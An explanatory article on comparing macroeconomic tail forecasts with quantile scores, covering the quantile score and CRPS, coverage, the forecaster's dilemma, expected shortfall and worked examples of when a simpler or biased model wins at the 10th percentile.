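# Comparing macroeconomic forecasts in the tails with quantile scores, and when a simpler model wins at the lower tail

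## What is forecast, and what makes a model simple or rich

Macroeconomic forecasters predict variables such as GDP growth, inflation and the unemployment rate months or years ahead. They traditionally publish a central forecast, which is one number for each variable. Many now also publish percentiles, which estimate how low or high the variable could plausibly turn out. Forecasters compare percentile forecasts from different models using the quantile score, which penalizes each forecast for its distance from the outcome and weighs misses on one side more heavily than misses on the other. Models often rank differently on this score than on their central forecasts, and at the low end of the distribution a model with few parameters sometimes beats a much larger one.

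### Percentiles and tails

A predictive distribution assigns probabilities to the values a variable might take at a future date, given what the forecaster knows today. Its 10th percentile, or quantile at level τ = 0.10, is the value that the outcome has a 10 percent chance of falling below. The 90th percentile is the value that the outcome has a 10 percent chance of exceeding. The lower tail is the part of the distribution below the 10th percentile, and the upper tail is the part above the 90th.

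Liberty Street Economics' *What Is “Outlook-at-Risk?”* (2023), a post on the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, gives estimates of the 10th percentile of average US real GDP growth over the next four quarters. The estimate was −9.9 percent in November 2008, during the financial crisis, and −0.1 percent in November 2019, when markets were calm. Growth after November 2008 was well above −9.9 percent, but that hardly counts against the forecast, since nine outcomes in ten should be above a 10th percentile. Judging such a forecast requires many outcomes, and there are only four GDP outcomes a year.

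Forecasts differ in their target as well as their percentile, and a model that does well on one target may not do well on another. The New York Fed's monthly *Outlook-at-Risk*, which grew out of this work, forecasts average GDP growth over four quarters, because growth varies a lot from one quarter to the next. For unemployment, it forecasts the rate four quarters ahead. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning*, mostly forecast the change in the unemployment rate over a single month.

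Much of the current interest in tails goes back to *Vulnerable Growth*, in which Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone (2019) related the distribution of future US growth to financial conditions. They found that when conditions tighten, expected growth falls and its volatility rises, so the lower percentiles vary a lot over time while the upper ones stay fairly stable. In an earlier version of the article, Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone (2016) argued that a central forecast may make the economy look healthier than it is because it ignores the risks around it. Economists now use the term growth-at-risk for a low percentile of future GDP growth, commonly the 5th or the 10th. Chi and colleagues trace the term to this work.

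Policymakers had been thinking about lopsided risks for some time. Carriero, Clark and Marcellino (2020), in *Capturing Macroeconomic Tail Risks with Bayesian Vector Autoregressions*, point to the Bank of England's fan charts for inflation, which can be wider on one side of the central path than on the other. They also cite the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates. Its members state each quarter whether they see the risks to growth, unemployment and inflation as balanced or tilted. The IMF uses growth-at-risk to monitor financial stability, and by that measure risks were still elevated in October 2025.

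A collection of central forecasts can't replace estimated percentiles, because the spread of possible outcomes can be wide even when forecasters agree on the most likely one. Liberty Street Economics compared the range of FOMC members' unemployment projections each December with the estimated distribution. The whole range fell between the 25th and 75th percentiles in every year except 2012 and 2020.

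The adverse tail, the end of the distribution with the bad outcomes, depends on the variable. For GDP growth it is the lower tail, which holds recessions. For the unemployment rate it is the upper tail, which holds slumps, while the lower tail holds low or falling unemployment. Inflation has no single adverse tail, because both very high and very low inflation do harm. The New York Fed (2023) described its inflation measure as one of "two-sided risks".

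The terms "upside" and "downside" can be misleading because sources use them differently. When the New York Fed refers to upside risk to the unemployment rate, it means a rise in unemployment, but Chi and colleagues use "upside risks" for the lower quantiles of unemployment, meaning the benign end. What it means for a simple model to win "at the lower tail" also depends on the variable, since the lower tail covers recessions for GDP growth but good times for unemployment.

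### The models

The **unconditional quantile** is the simplest forecast. For the 10th percentile, the forecaster uses the value that a tenth of past outcomes fall below, whatever the current state of the economy. The forecast changes only when new outcomes are added to the data.

An **autoregression** predicts a variable from its own recent values. Adding **GARCH** (generalised autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity) lets the variance of its errors change over time. Large errors raise the predicted variance of later errors, which spreads the forecast percentiles apart. The smallest common version has five parameters, two for the mean and three for the variance.

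**Quantile regression** estimates one percentile directly. For the 10th percentile, it minimises the quantile score to fit a line, usually a function of a few predictors such as financial conditions, with about a tenth of past outcomes below it. Each percentile has its own slopes, so tight credit can lower the 10th percentile without changing the 90th.

A **BVAR-SV** is a Bayesian vector autoregression with stochastic volatility. The vector autoregression predicts each variable from the recent past of all the variables, so the number of coefficients grows quickly as variables are added. With four lags, five variables need 100 slopes and 25 variables need 2,500. A Bayesian prior keeps most of these slopes close to preset values, typically zero. Stochastic volatility lets the error variances drift over time with random shocks of their own, whereas in GARCH past errors determine the variance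 exactly.

**Regression trees** sort observations by yes-or-no questions, such as whether output fell last quarter or whether interest rates are above some threshold, and predict one value for each resulting group. The variant that recurs in this literature, Bayesian additive regression trees (BART), adds up many small trees. *Predicting Tail-Risks for the Italian Economy* (Boeck, Marcellino and colleagues, 2025) uses 250. **Gaussian processes** have no explicit formula. They start from a prior over functions, under which similar values of the predictors should give similar forecasts, and update it with the data.

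A **neural network** forms weighted sums of the predictors, passes them through one or more hidden layers that can transform them nonlinearly, and combines the results into a forecast. Chi and colleagues train theirs on the quantile score, separately for each percentile. Without the hidden layers, the network is an ordinary linear quantile regression, so it contains the simpler model as a special case.

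### Three ways to be richer

One model can be richer than another in three ways. It can use more predictors. It can have a more flexible functional form, so that the relationship between predictors and forecast can curve, jump or shift over time. It can also have a more flexible distribution, whose spread and shape can change with the data. A model that is rich in one of these ways can be simple in the others.

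| Model | Predictors | Functional form | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional quantile | None | Constant | No assumed shape, but fixed apart from new data |
| Autoregression with GARCH | The variable's own past | Linear | Usually normal errors, variance follows past errors |
| Quantile regression | Usually a few | Linear, separate for each percentile | No assumed shape |
| BVAR-SV | The past of several variables | Linear | Usually normal errors, variance drifts |
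| BART, Gaussian process | The past of several variables | Free | Usually normal errors, variance constant or drifting |
| Neural network | Often very many | Linear to very free | No assumed shape when fitted percentile by percentile |

The distribution column is the least familiar. The simplest option is a normal distribution with constant variance, whose percentiles all move up and down together with the mean. A richer model lets the variance change over time. Boeck and colleagues also try errors that follow a t-distribution, which makes extreme values more likely. Adrian and colleagues go further, using quantile regression to estimate four percentiles of growth and then fitting a skewed t-distribution to them each quarter. That distribution has separate parameters for location, scale, fatness of the tails and lopsidedness.

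A symmetric distribution can have a lower tail that moves much more than its upper tail if its mean and variance change together. Carriero and colleagues illustrate this with a normal distribution that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in one period. In the next period a recession begins, the mean drops to −2 and the standard deviation doubles to 2. The 5th percentile falls from −1.65 to −5.29, while the 95th falls only from 1.65 to 1.29. *Vulnerable Growth* finds the same pattern of a volatile lower tail and a stable upper one, but that pattern alone doesn't show that a model needs skewness.

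Distinguishing the three kinds of richness also helps in interpreting comparisons between models. Boeck and colleagues combine four forms for the mean (linear with constant coefficients, linear with drifting coefficients, BART and Gaussian processes) with different treatments of the errors, and they run the models on sets of 5 to 25 variables, so one feature can be changed while the others stay fixed. By contrast, a GARCH model and a quantile regression on financial conditions differ in both their predictors and their treatment of the distribution, so we cannot tell from the result which difference explains why one performs better.

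The number of variables is a poor guide even to the first kind of richness, because of shrinkage. Shrinkage pulls estimated coefficients toward zero or another preset value so that they respond less to noise. Bayesian priors and penalties on large coefficients both do this. Chi and colleagues feed 130 predictors into their network and add to the quantile score a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights. When λ is zero, the network is free to fit noise in the data. As λ grows, the weights shrink, and in the limit only the constant remains, because it carries no penalty. The constant with the best quantile score on past data is the unconditional quantile, so a model with 130 predictors can give the same forecasts as a model with none.

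To place models between these extremes, Chi and colleagues measure how much the fitted forecasts move. Their complexity index is

r = (variance of the model's fitted forecasts) / (variance of the fitted forecasts without any penalty),

with both variances taken over the first stretch of data. It runs from 0, a flat line at the unconditional quantile, to 1, the most volatile forecasts the model can produce. At r = 0.1 the forecasts have about a third of the standard deviation they would have without the penalty. Such a model, for all its 130 predictors, can be tamer than an unpenalised regression on a handful. The index has its own limits, since it compresses the architecture of the network and the strength of the penalty into one number, and quite different models can share a value. Still, it is closer than a list of variables to what matters for forecasting, namely how freely the model follows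 its data.

### Mean error and out-of-sample comparison

Forecasters have long ranked models by how far the central forecast lands from the outcome, and two measures dominate. If e₁, …, eₙ are the errors of n forecasts, then

MAE = (|e₁| + … + |eₙ|) / n and RMSE = √((e₁² + … + eₙ²) / n).

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of a miss. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared miss, so large misses count for much more. Suppose one model misses four outcomes by 1, 1, 1 and 5 percentage points, and another misses all four by 2.5. The first has the lower MAE (2 against 2.5) but the higher RMSE (about 2.65 against 2.5), so even for central forecasts the better model depends on the measure. Forecasting the mean of the distribution minimises expected squared error, while forecasting the median, the 50th percentile, minimises expected absolute error.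 Both measures use only the central forecast, so two models with the same central forecasts tie on both, however much their 10th percentiles differ.

Any of these measures can mislead if the forecaster computes it on the data used to estimate the model. Extra parameters nearly always improve the fit to the past, and with 130 predictors and no penalty the fit can be almost perfect. An out-of-sample comparison removes this advantage because each forecast uses only data from before the outcome it predicts. Chi and colleagues first estimate their models on data from 1960 to January 1980 and forecast February. They then add a month, re-estimate and forecast again, and repeat this for more than four decades. They use the forecasts up to the end of 1999 to choose the penalty and the architecture. They keep those choices fixed from 2000 on, because a model tested on the months used to tune it would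 look better than it is.

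## Computing the quantile score and reading it

MAE and RMSE treat misses above and below the forecast alike, which doesn't suit a 10th percentile, since most outcomes should be above it. For a forecast q at level τ and an outcome y, the quantile score is

QS = (y − q)(τ − 1{y ≤ q}),

where 1{y ≤ q} equals 1 if the outcome is at or below the forecast and 0 if it is above. Each point of distance costs τ when the outcome is above the forecast and 1 − τ when it is below. Lower scores are better, and a forecast that hits the outcome exactly scores zero. The same formula also goes by the names pinball loss, tick loss and check loss.

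If the 10th-percentile forecast for GDP growth is −1 and growth turns out to be 2, the score is 3 × 0.1 = 0.30. If growth is −3 instead, the score is (−2) × (−0.9) = 1.80, six times as large even though the miss is smaller. At the 90th percentile the weights swap, to 0.9 for outcomes above the forecast and 0.1 for outcomes below it. At the median both weights are 0.5, so the average score is half the MAE, and comparing forecasts at τ = 0.50 is equivalent to comparing them on MAE.

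A more pessimistic forecaster who says −3 scores 0.50 when growth is 2 and zero when growth is −3. Compared with the scores for a forecast of −1, that is 0.20 higher (worse) in the good quarter and 1.80 lower in the bad one. The two forecasters have the same average score if one quarter in ten is bad, and the more pessimistic one does better if bad quarters are more common.

### Why the true percentile scores best

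The same reasoning works for any distribution with a finite mean. Let F(q) be the probability of an outcome at or below q. Raising the forecast by a small amount saves τ per point whenever the outcome is above q, which has probability 1 − F(q). It costs an extra 1 − τ per point whenever the outcome is below q, which has probability F(q). The expected score S(q) therefore has the slope

S′(q) = −τ(1 − F(q)) + (1 − τ)F(q) = F(q) − τ.

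The slope is zero where F(q) = τ, which is the definition of the quantile. It is negative below that point and positive above it, so the point is a minimum. Forecasters therefore minimize their expected score by reporting the percentile they believe in. Statisticians call a score with this property consistent for the quantile.

The slope of the expected score is also small near the true quantile, so moderate errors raise it only slightly. Suppose growth is normal with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. The true 10th percentile is −0.56, and forecasting it every quarter gives an expected score of 0.351. A forecast one point too high scores 0.405, and a forecast one point too low scores 0.386. A 5 percent gap between two models, which is typical of published tables, can mean that one of them is consistently off by about 0.6 percentage points.

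If the loss from a forecast error is proportional to its size, the best number to plan on is a quantile, and the ratio of the losses from overpredicting and underpredicting by the same amount determines its level τ. Zens and Bijak (2026), in *Distributional Forecasting of EU Asylum Applications with Dynamic Multivariate Count Models*, argue for upper percentiles because a shortage of reception places does more harm than empty beds. A 10th percentile of growth suits a user for whom a point of overprediction does nine times as much harm as a point of underprediction.

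### Conventions in published tables

Some authors multiply the score by 2, so that the score at the median equals the absolute error. Others divide it by τ(1 − τ), which is 0.09 at the 10th percentile and 0.25 at the median. Without that division, scores are smaller in the tails than in the center even when the forecasts are equally good. If a forecaster knows the true distribution of a normal variable with a standard deviation of 1, the expected score is 0.18 at the 10th percentile and 0.40 at the median. Dividing by τ(1 − τ) changes these to 1.95 and 1.60.

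Neither constant affects how forecasts rank at a single percentile. Dividing by τ(1 − τ) does affect an average across percentiles, because it gives the tails more weight.

Many tables avoid the issue by reporting the ratio of a model's score to a benchmark model's score, in which constant factors cancel. A skill score is 1 minus that ratio, so higher is better. Some statisticians reverse the sign of the score itself, as Gneiting and Raftery (2005) do in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, so that the forecaster maximises it. Here is the same result at the 10th percentile under each convention.

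| Convention | Benchmark | Competitor | Better is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula above | 0.38 | 0.32 | Lower |
| Times 2 | 0.76 | 0.63 | Lower |
| Divided by τ(1 − τ) | 4.22 | 3.50 | Lower |
| Sign reversed | −0.38 | −0.32 | Higher |
| Ratio to benchmark | 1.00 | 0.83 | Lower |
| Skill score | 0 | 0.17 | Higher |

The numbers come from *Specification Choices in Quantile Regression for Empirical Macroeconomics* by Carriero, Clark and Marcellino (2022), who use the formula without the factor of 2 and report ratios. They forecast US GDP growth one quarter ahead with three sets of predictors and several ways of estimating a quantile regression. Their results for the 10th percentile from 1985 to 2019 are in a single row, which is split here by predictor set.

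| Estimation method | 2 predictors | 9 predictors | 29 predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain quantile regression | 0.38 (score) | – | – |
| Ridge penalty | 1.06 | 1.12 | 1.05 |
| Average of one-indicator regressions | – | 1.02 | 0.99 |
| Partial quantile regression | – | 0.95 | 0.83† |
| Bayesian, Minnesota prior | 1.03 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Bayesian, Minnesota prior with estimated strength | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
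| Bayesian, horseshoe prior | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

All the methods below the first line shrink the coefficients or reduce their number. Partial quantile regression, for example, condenses the indicators into a single index built to predict the target percentile.

The row begins with the benchmark, plain quantile regression on last quarter's growth and an index of financial conditions, which had an average score of 0.38. Adding a ridge penalty made the score 6 percent worse. Partial quantile regression on 29 predictors scored about 0.32, 17 percent better than the benchmark. The dagger means this improvement is significant at the 10 percent level in a one-sided test.

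The only actual score in the row is 0.38, and the other entries are ratios to it, including those for the larger predictor sets. An entry in the last column therefore reflects both the additional predictors and the different estimation method. Separating the two effects would require an entry for plain quantile regression on 29 predictors, which the row doesn't have. Two competitors can be compared by dividing their ratios. On 29 predictors, partial quantile regression beats the Minnesota prior by about 7 percent (0.83/0.89 = 0.93). The dagger doesn't apply to that comparison because the test was against the benchmark.

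Raw scores can't be compared across variables. For the unemployment rate one quarter ahead, the benchmark score at the 10th percentile in the same table is 0.04, about a tenth of the score for growth. The difference is mostly because the unemployment rate moves by a few tenths of a point in a quarter, while annualised growth moves by several points.

### What coverage leaves out

The obvious check on a 10th percentile forecast is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall below the forecast, which should be close to 10 percent. But a forecaster can achieve that without knowing anything about the economy, by forecasting growth of +100 percent in a randomly chosen tenth of the quarters and −100 percent in the rest. Coverage is then exactly 10 percent as long as growth stays between these extremes. The average quantile score of these forecasts is 18, compared with 0.38 for the quantile regression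 above.

The unconditional quantile is a more serious case. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) compares forecasters of an outcome that is the sum of two independent parts, each normal with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. An informed forecaster knows the first part, much as a forecaster of growth may know the state of the credit market. An uninformed one knows only the long-run distribution. Both have perfect coverage at every percentile. At the 10th, the formula gives an expected score of 0.175 for the informed forecaster and 0.248 for the uninformed one, which is 41 percent worse because the uninformed forecast never changes.

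The informed forecaster can win even with some bias. If its forecasts are all half a unit too high, 22 percent of outcomes fall below them instead of 10 percent, but the expected score is still only 0.202. A model with poor coverage can therefore deserve to beat one with perfect coverage, although the bias is worth correcting. The next section splits the score into components that separate the effect of bias from the effect of information.

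Ehm and colleagues also give a real-data example from wind power. Two models forecast the 90th percentile of wind speed two hours ahead, for 5,136 hours in 2003. Their coverage was nearly the same, at 89.7 and 90.9 percent. The more elaborate model's forecasts averaged 9.2 metres per second, against 9.7 for the other, so it achieved similar coverage with a tighter upper limit, and it also had better scores.

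### From quantile scores to the CRPS

A forecaster who publishes a whole distribution has a quantile score at every level. Averaging them over all levels from 0 to 1 and doubling the result gives the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), whose usual definition is

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

Here F is the forecast distribution and z runs over all values the variable could take. The two are the same because the distance between a quantile forecast and the outcome can be split into small steps, each at some value z. A step above the outcome adds 1 − τ to the score at every level from F(z) to 1, since the quantiles at those levels lie above z. Summed over those levels, this comes to (1 − F(z))²/2. A step below the outcome adds τ at every level from 0 to F(z), which comes to F(z)²/2. Adding up the steps gives half the integral above. If the forecast is a single number with no spread,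 the CRPS reduces to the absolute error.

Because the CRPS covers the whole distribution, it can hide how well a forecast does in the tails. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, proposed weighted versions. The quantile-weighted CRPS multiplies each quantile score by a weight that depends on its level, (1 − τ)² to emphasise the lower tail or τ² to emphasise the upper tail. The threshold-weighted CRPS instead weights values of z inside the integral, so it can emphasise, say, growth below zero. Both versions remain proper, so forecasters minimise their expected score by reporting the distribution they believe in.

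In practice, forecasters use a handful of quantile levels. Carriero and colleagues use nine, from 0.1 to 0.9. They multiply each quantile score by its weight, add the results and multiply the sum by 2/9. The lower-tail weights are 0.81 for the 10th percentile, 0.25 for the median and 0.01 for the 90th percentile.

These weights emphasise the tail less than they seem to, because raw quantile scores are larger in the middle of the distribution. For the benchmark in the table above, the 10th percentile accounts for about 17 percent of the lower-tail CRPS, while the median and the levels above it account for a quarter. The ridge regression on nine predictors is 12 percent worse than the benchmark at the 10th percentile but 3 percent better on the lower-tail CRPS. The 10th percentile's own score is therefore the better measure of forecast accuracy at that level.

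### Scoring only the bad quarters

If we compare models only on the quarters in which growth was worst, as seems natural after a recession, we reward forecasters who always predict disaster. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) demonstrate the problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma* with 10,000 simulated outcomes, each the sum of a predictable and an unpredictable part. One forecaster knows the predictable part and issues the correct distribution. An unconditional forecaster always issues the long-run distribution. An "extremist" shifts the correct distribution up by 2.5, when the standard deviation of the outcomes is only 1. The example concerns high outcomes, but the same argument applies to low ones.

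| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, highest 5 percent only | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best when only extreme outcomes are counted. A forecaster who expects to be judged only after extreme events therefore has to choose between forecasting honestly and having a good record, which is why the problem is called the forecaster's dilemma.

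The quantile score has the same problem. If growth again has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, and we score only the quarters with negative growth, the forecast that minimises the expected score is the 10th percentile among those quarters, −2.3, rather than the true 10th percentile, −0.56. Lerch and colleagues find that the distortion is worst when outcomes are hard to predict. In their simulations, the correct forecaster wins even on the extreme cases if the predictable part of the outcome is large enough, but it rarely is in macroeconomic forecasting.

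The remedy is to score every quarter with a score that emphasizes the tail, such as the quantile score at a low τ or a weighted CRPS. The last column of the table counts all outcomes and puts the weight on values of z above 1.64, the long-run 95th percentile. The score now penalizes the extremist for predicting very high values when the outcome is ordinary, which restores the correct ranking. However, emphasizing the tail leaves the correct and the unconditional forecaster with almost equal scores.

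Splitting a table into recessions and expansions raises the same difficulty, because the outcome determines which group each quarter falls in. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) makes this point about any sorting of forecasts by outcome, even if every forecast is assigned to a group. An analyst can safely sort by what forecasters knew beforehand, for example by comparing models on quarters that began with tight financial conditions or quarters for which the forecasts were low.

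### Expected shortfall needs a partner

The 10th percentile marks where the worst tenth of outcomes begins, but it doesn't depend on how bad those outcomes get. Expected shortfall is the average outcome within that worst tenth. In the normal example it is −1.5, compared with a 10th percentile of −0.56. Some of the work on macroeconomic tail risk reports expected shortfall, so ranking models on it directly would be useful, but no score can rank them by expected shortfall alone.

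The reason is a property that any such score would need, which *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) attributes to Gneiting. Suppose the expected score is lowest at −3 under each of two distributions. If a coin toss decides which distribution applies, the expected score is the average of the two, so it must also be lowest at −3. Expected shortfall does not have this property. Suppose growth is certain to be −3 under the first distribution. Under the second, it is −6 with probability 5 percent and 0 otherwise, so the worst tenth is half −6 and half 0. Expected shortfall is −3 in both cases. With the coin toss, growth is −6 with probability 2.5 percent, −3 with probability 50 percent and 0 otherwise. The worst tenth is now one quarter −6 and three quarters −3, so expected shortfall is −3.75.

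Forecasters can get around this by scoring expected shortfall together with the quantile, as Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, explain. (Value at risk is the term for a quantile in finance.) If e is the forecast of expected shortfall, one joint score is

QS + exp(e) × (e − v − 1), where v = q − 1{y ≤ q}(q − y)/τ.

The average of v equals the expected shortfall when q is the true quantile and is lower for any other q, so misreporting q raises both parts of the expected score. Given the true q, setting the derivative of the expected score with respect to e to zero gives e equal to the average of v, so the best e is the true expected shortfall. Because the joint score evaluates the quantile and expected shortfall forecasts together, a model can win on it through a better quantile alone. Reporting the plain quantile score as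 well helps show where a win comes from.

### Other scores with the same target

The exponential in the joint score is one choice among many, and the ordinary quantile score involves a similar choice. Ehm and colleagues give the general form. Every score

(1{y ≤ q} − τ)(g(q) − g(y)),

in which g is a function that never decreases, has its lowest expected value at the true quantile, and apart from technical exceptions no other score does. The usual quantile score is the case g(z) = z. A different g stretches some parts of the scale, so that a point of distance there counts for more.

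Changing g can reverse the ranking of two imperfect models. Suppose growth is 3 in nine quarters and −4 in the tenth. Model A forecasts a 10th percentile of 0 for the normal quarters and −3 for the bad one. Model B forecasts 1 and −2.2. On the usual score, B has the lower (better) average, 0.34 against 0.36, because its forecasts are closer in the normal quarters. If g doubles the part of the distance between forecast and outcome that lies below zero, A has the lower average, 0.45 against 0.50. This differs from scoring only the bad quarters. The extra weight applies to a range of growth rates whatever the outcome, so honest forecasts still have the best expected score.

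Patton (2020), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, shows that all consistent scores rank two models the same way if both models are correctly specified, their parameters contain no estimation error, and one forecaster knows everything the other knows. If any of these conditions fails, the ranking may reverse from one score to another. Macroeconomic models are approximations with estimated parameters, so comparisons between them do not meet the conditions.

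The evidence from actual forecasts is for the mean, which also has a family of consistent scores. Patton compared inflation forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters with those of US households in the Michigan survey. The professionals did better on squared error, but the households did better on scores from the same family that penalise misses in one direction more heavily. Ehm and colleagues found a similar pattern over 129 quarters. The households did better on the high-inflation part of the scale, perhaps because they came closer to the high rates before 1992. The differences were within sampling error throughout.

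Patton concludes that whoever commissions a forecast should announce one specific score in advance. Ehm and colleagues offer a check for when no score was announced. They break every consistent score into elementary scores, one for each threshold θ. At the 10th percentile, the elementary score is 0.9 if only the forecast is above θ, 0.1 if only the outcome is above θ, and zero otherwise.

An elementary score can be read as the penalty for a wrong decision. For example, a finance ministry might prepare a support package whenever the forecast 10th percentile of growth is at or below zero. With θ = 0, the score is 0.9 if the ministry is unprepared for a contraction and 0.1 if it prepares for one that doesn't happen. The usual quantile score adds up the elementary scores over all thresholds with equal weight, and another choice of g weights some thresholds more than others.

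A Murphy diagram, as Ehm and colleagues call it, plots each model's average elementary score against θ. If one model's curve is never above the other's, that model is at least as good in the sample on every consistent score, whatever the choice of g. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on which thresholds matter to the user. In the example, model B has lower average elementary scores for thresholds between 0 and 1, and model A has lower ones between −3 and −2.2. A ministry that acts when the 10th percentile falls to −2.5 should therefore use A, even though B has the better quantile score.

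## Why a model can lose on mean error and win at the 10th percentile

If a forecast distribution has centre μ and spread σ, its percentile at level τ is

q = μ + σz,

where z depends on τ and on the shape of the distribution. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, z is −1.28 at the 10th percentile, 0 at the median and 1.28 at the 90th. RMSE and MAE test only the centre, so a model can do worse on both and still have the better 10th percentile.

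The shape of a distribution can have little effect on its 10th percentile, even when its tails are fat. A t-distribution with five degrees of freedom has much fatter tails than a normal distribution, yet its 10th percentile is 1.14 standard deviations below the mean, closer than the normal's 1.28. The fat tails appear further out, at the 1st percentile, which is 2.61 standard deviations below the mean for the t-distribution and 2.33 for the normal. The examples below use normal distributions, so the forecasts differ only in their centre and spread.

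Suppose a model's centre is off by Δμ and its spread by Δσ. Its percentile is then off by Δμ + zΔσ. Since the expected quantile score has slope F(q) − τ, a small error in the percentile raises the expected score by about half the squared error times f, the density of outcomes at the true percentile:

increase in score ≈ ½f × (Δμ² + z²Δσ² + 2zΔμΔσ).

The first two terms in the brackets are the same at the 10th and 90th percentiles, but the last one changes sign with z. If a forecast's centre is too high and its spread too wide, the two errors offset each other at the 10th percentile and add up at the 90th. Mean squared error contains only Δμ². Estimation noise, which tends to grow with the number of parameters, affects both Δμ and Δσ.

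### A win by luck

Suppose outcomes are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Every quarter, model A forecasts a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1.234, and model B forecasts a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.8. Model A's mean and standard deviation are both too high, while model B's mean is correct but its standard deviation is too low.

A's 10th percentile is 0.3 − 1.28 × 1.234 = −1.28, which is the true value. Its two errors cancel there, because the high centre raises the percentile by 0.3 and the excess spread lowers it by 0.3. At the 90th percentile both errors raise the forecast, so A gives 1.88 instead of 1.28. B's 10th and 90th percentiles are −1.03 and 1.03, each about a quarter of a point too close to zero.

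With standard normal outcomes, the expected quantile score of a forecast q is

φ(q) + q(Φ(q) − τ),

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(q) is the probability of an outcome at or below q. For A at the 10th percentile, Φ(q) equals τ, so the second term vanishes and the score is φ(−1.28) = 0.175, the lowest possible. For B, the first term is 0.236 and the second is −1.03 × (0.153 − 0.100) = −0.054, which gives 0.182.

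| | Model A | Model B | True distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 1.044 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Score, 10th percentile | 0.175 | 0.182 | 0.175 |
| Score, median | 0.417 | 0.399 | 0.399 |
| Score, 90th percentile | 0.200 | 0.182 | 0.175 |
| CRPS | 0.594 | 0.570 | 0.564 |
| Coverage, 10th percentile | 10.0% | 15.3% | 10% |
| Coverage, median | 61.8% | 50.0% | 50% |
| Coverage, 90th percentile | 97.0% | 84.7% | 90% |

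Model A wins at the 10th percentile by about 4 percent and loses everywhere else. The win comes from its bias, not from special information about bad outcomes. If its centre were 0.3 too low instead of 0.3 too high, it would win at the 90th percentile and lose at the 10th. Correcting the bias would remove the win, because with a mean of 0 and the same spread, its score at the 10th percentile rises to 0.182, level with B's.

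### A win with a cause

A better explanation for the same pattern of rankings can be that growth tends to fall and become more volatile at the same time. In the earlier example from Carriero and colleagues, a recession lowers mean growth from 0 to −2 and raises its standard deviation from 1 to 2. The 10th percentile falls from −1.28 to −4.56, while the 90th falls only from 1.28 to 0.56.

Suppose one quarter in ten is a recession. A forecaster who always knows the state of the economy has an expected score of 0.193 at both percentiles. One who always uses the unconditional quantile has an expected score of 0.262 at the 10th percentile, which is 36 percent worse, and 0.195 at the 90th, which is 1 percent worse. Nearly all the gain from tracking the economy is therefore at the lower tail.

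Now take two imperfect models. A steady model always forecasts a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A volatility model correctly doubles its standard deviation in recessions but misses the fall in the mean. It is also biased, because it centres its forecast on 0.3 in every quarter.

| | RMSE | Score, 10th percentile | Score, 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady model | 1.30 | 0.272 | 0.195 |
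| Volatility model | 1.38 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| True distribution | 1.14 | 0.193 | 0.193 |

Like model A, the volatility model loses to the steady model on RMSE and at the 90th percentile but wins at the 10th, here by 13 percent. In a recession, the steady model's centre is 2 points too high and its spread is 1 point too narrow. These errors add up at the 10th percentile, which is 3.28 points too high, and by luck largely cancel at the 90th, which is only 0.72 points too high. The volatility model has the right spread, so both of its percentiles are 2.3 points too high, which is more accurate than the steady model at the 10th and less accurate at the 90th.

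Model A's win depends on two errors staying the same size, whereas the volatility model should win again in any recession that brings more volatility. Some evidence suggests that US recessions do. Carriero and colleagues estimate a five-variable BVAR-SV on data since the early 1970s and find a correlation of −0.3 between the volatility of GDP growth and growth itself, averaged over four quarters. For unemployment, the upper tail moves more.

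A gain in one tail that looks large in hindsight may be small in real-time forecasts. Carriero and colleagues compare how much expected shortfall in the lowest 5 percent of the distribution varies with how much its counterpart at the top varies. For growth over four quarters, the lower measure is 1.9 times as variable as the upper one when they estimate the BVAR-SV on the full sample, but only 0.9 times as variable in real-time forecasts from 1985 to 2018. For quantile regression, the ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.2. Both ratios may fall partly because the real-time forecasts start later and leave out the recessions of the 1970s and early 1980s.

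### Coverage at three percentiles together

Model A and the volatility model have the same record of wins and losses, so we can't tell them apart by rankings alone. A quick next check is to look at coverage at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles together. A's coverage looks perfect at the 10th percentile, but 61.8 percent of outcomes are below its median forecast and 97.0 percent are below its 90th percentile forecast, compared with targets of 50 and 90 percent.

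If outcomes are roughly normal, we can also estimate the size of the errors from these shares. A share of 61.8 percent corresponds to a point 0.3 standard deviations above the mean, so A's centre is too high by that amount. Shares of 10.0 and 97.0 percent correspond to −1.28 and 1.88, which are 3.16 standard deviations apart. The 10th and 90th percentiles should be 2.56 apart, so A's spread is 23 percent too wide. By the same calculation, B's centre is correct and its spread is 20 percent too narrow.

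Coverage is estimated from a sample. With 134 independent quarters, about the length of the real-time sample from 1985 to 2018, its standard error is 2.6 percentage points at the 10th and 90th percentiles and 4.3 at the median. A's coverage would miss its target by about 2.7 standard errors at both the median and the 90th percentile, which is enough to notice, but an error half that size would often go undetected.

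The BVAR-SV of Carriero and colleagues had a 12.5 percent lower RMSE than a quantile regression for growth one quarter ahead, but its quantile score at the 5th percentile was 10 percent worse. Only 1.5 percent of outcomes fell below its 5th percentile forecast, compared with 4.5 percent for the quantile regression, so its lower tail was too pessimistic.

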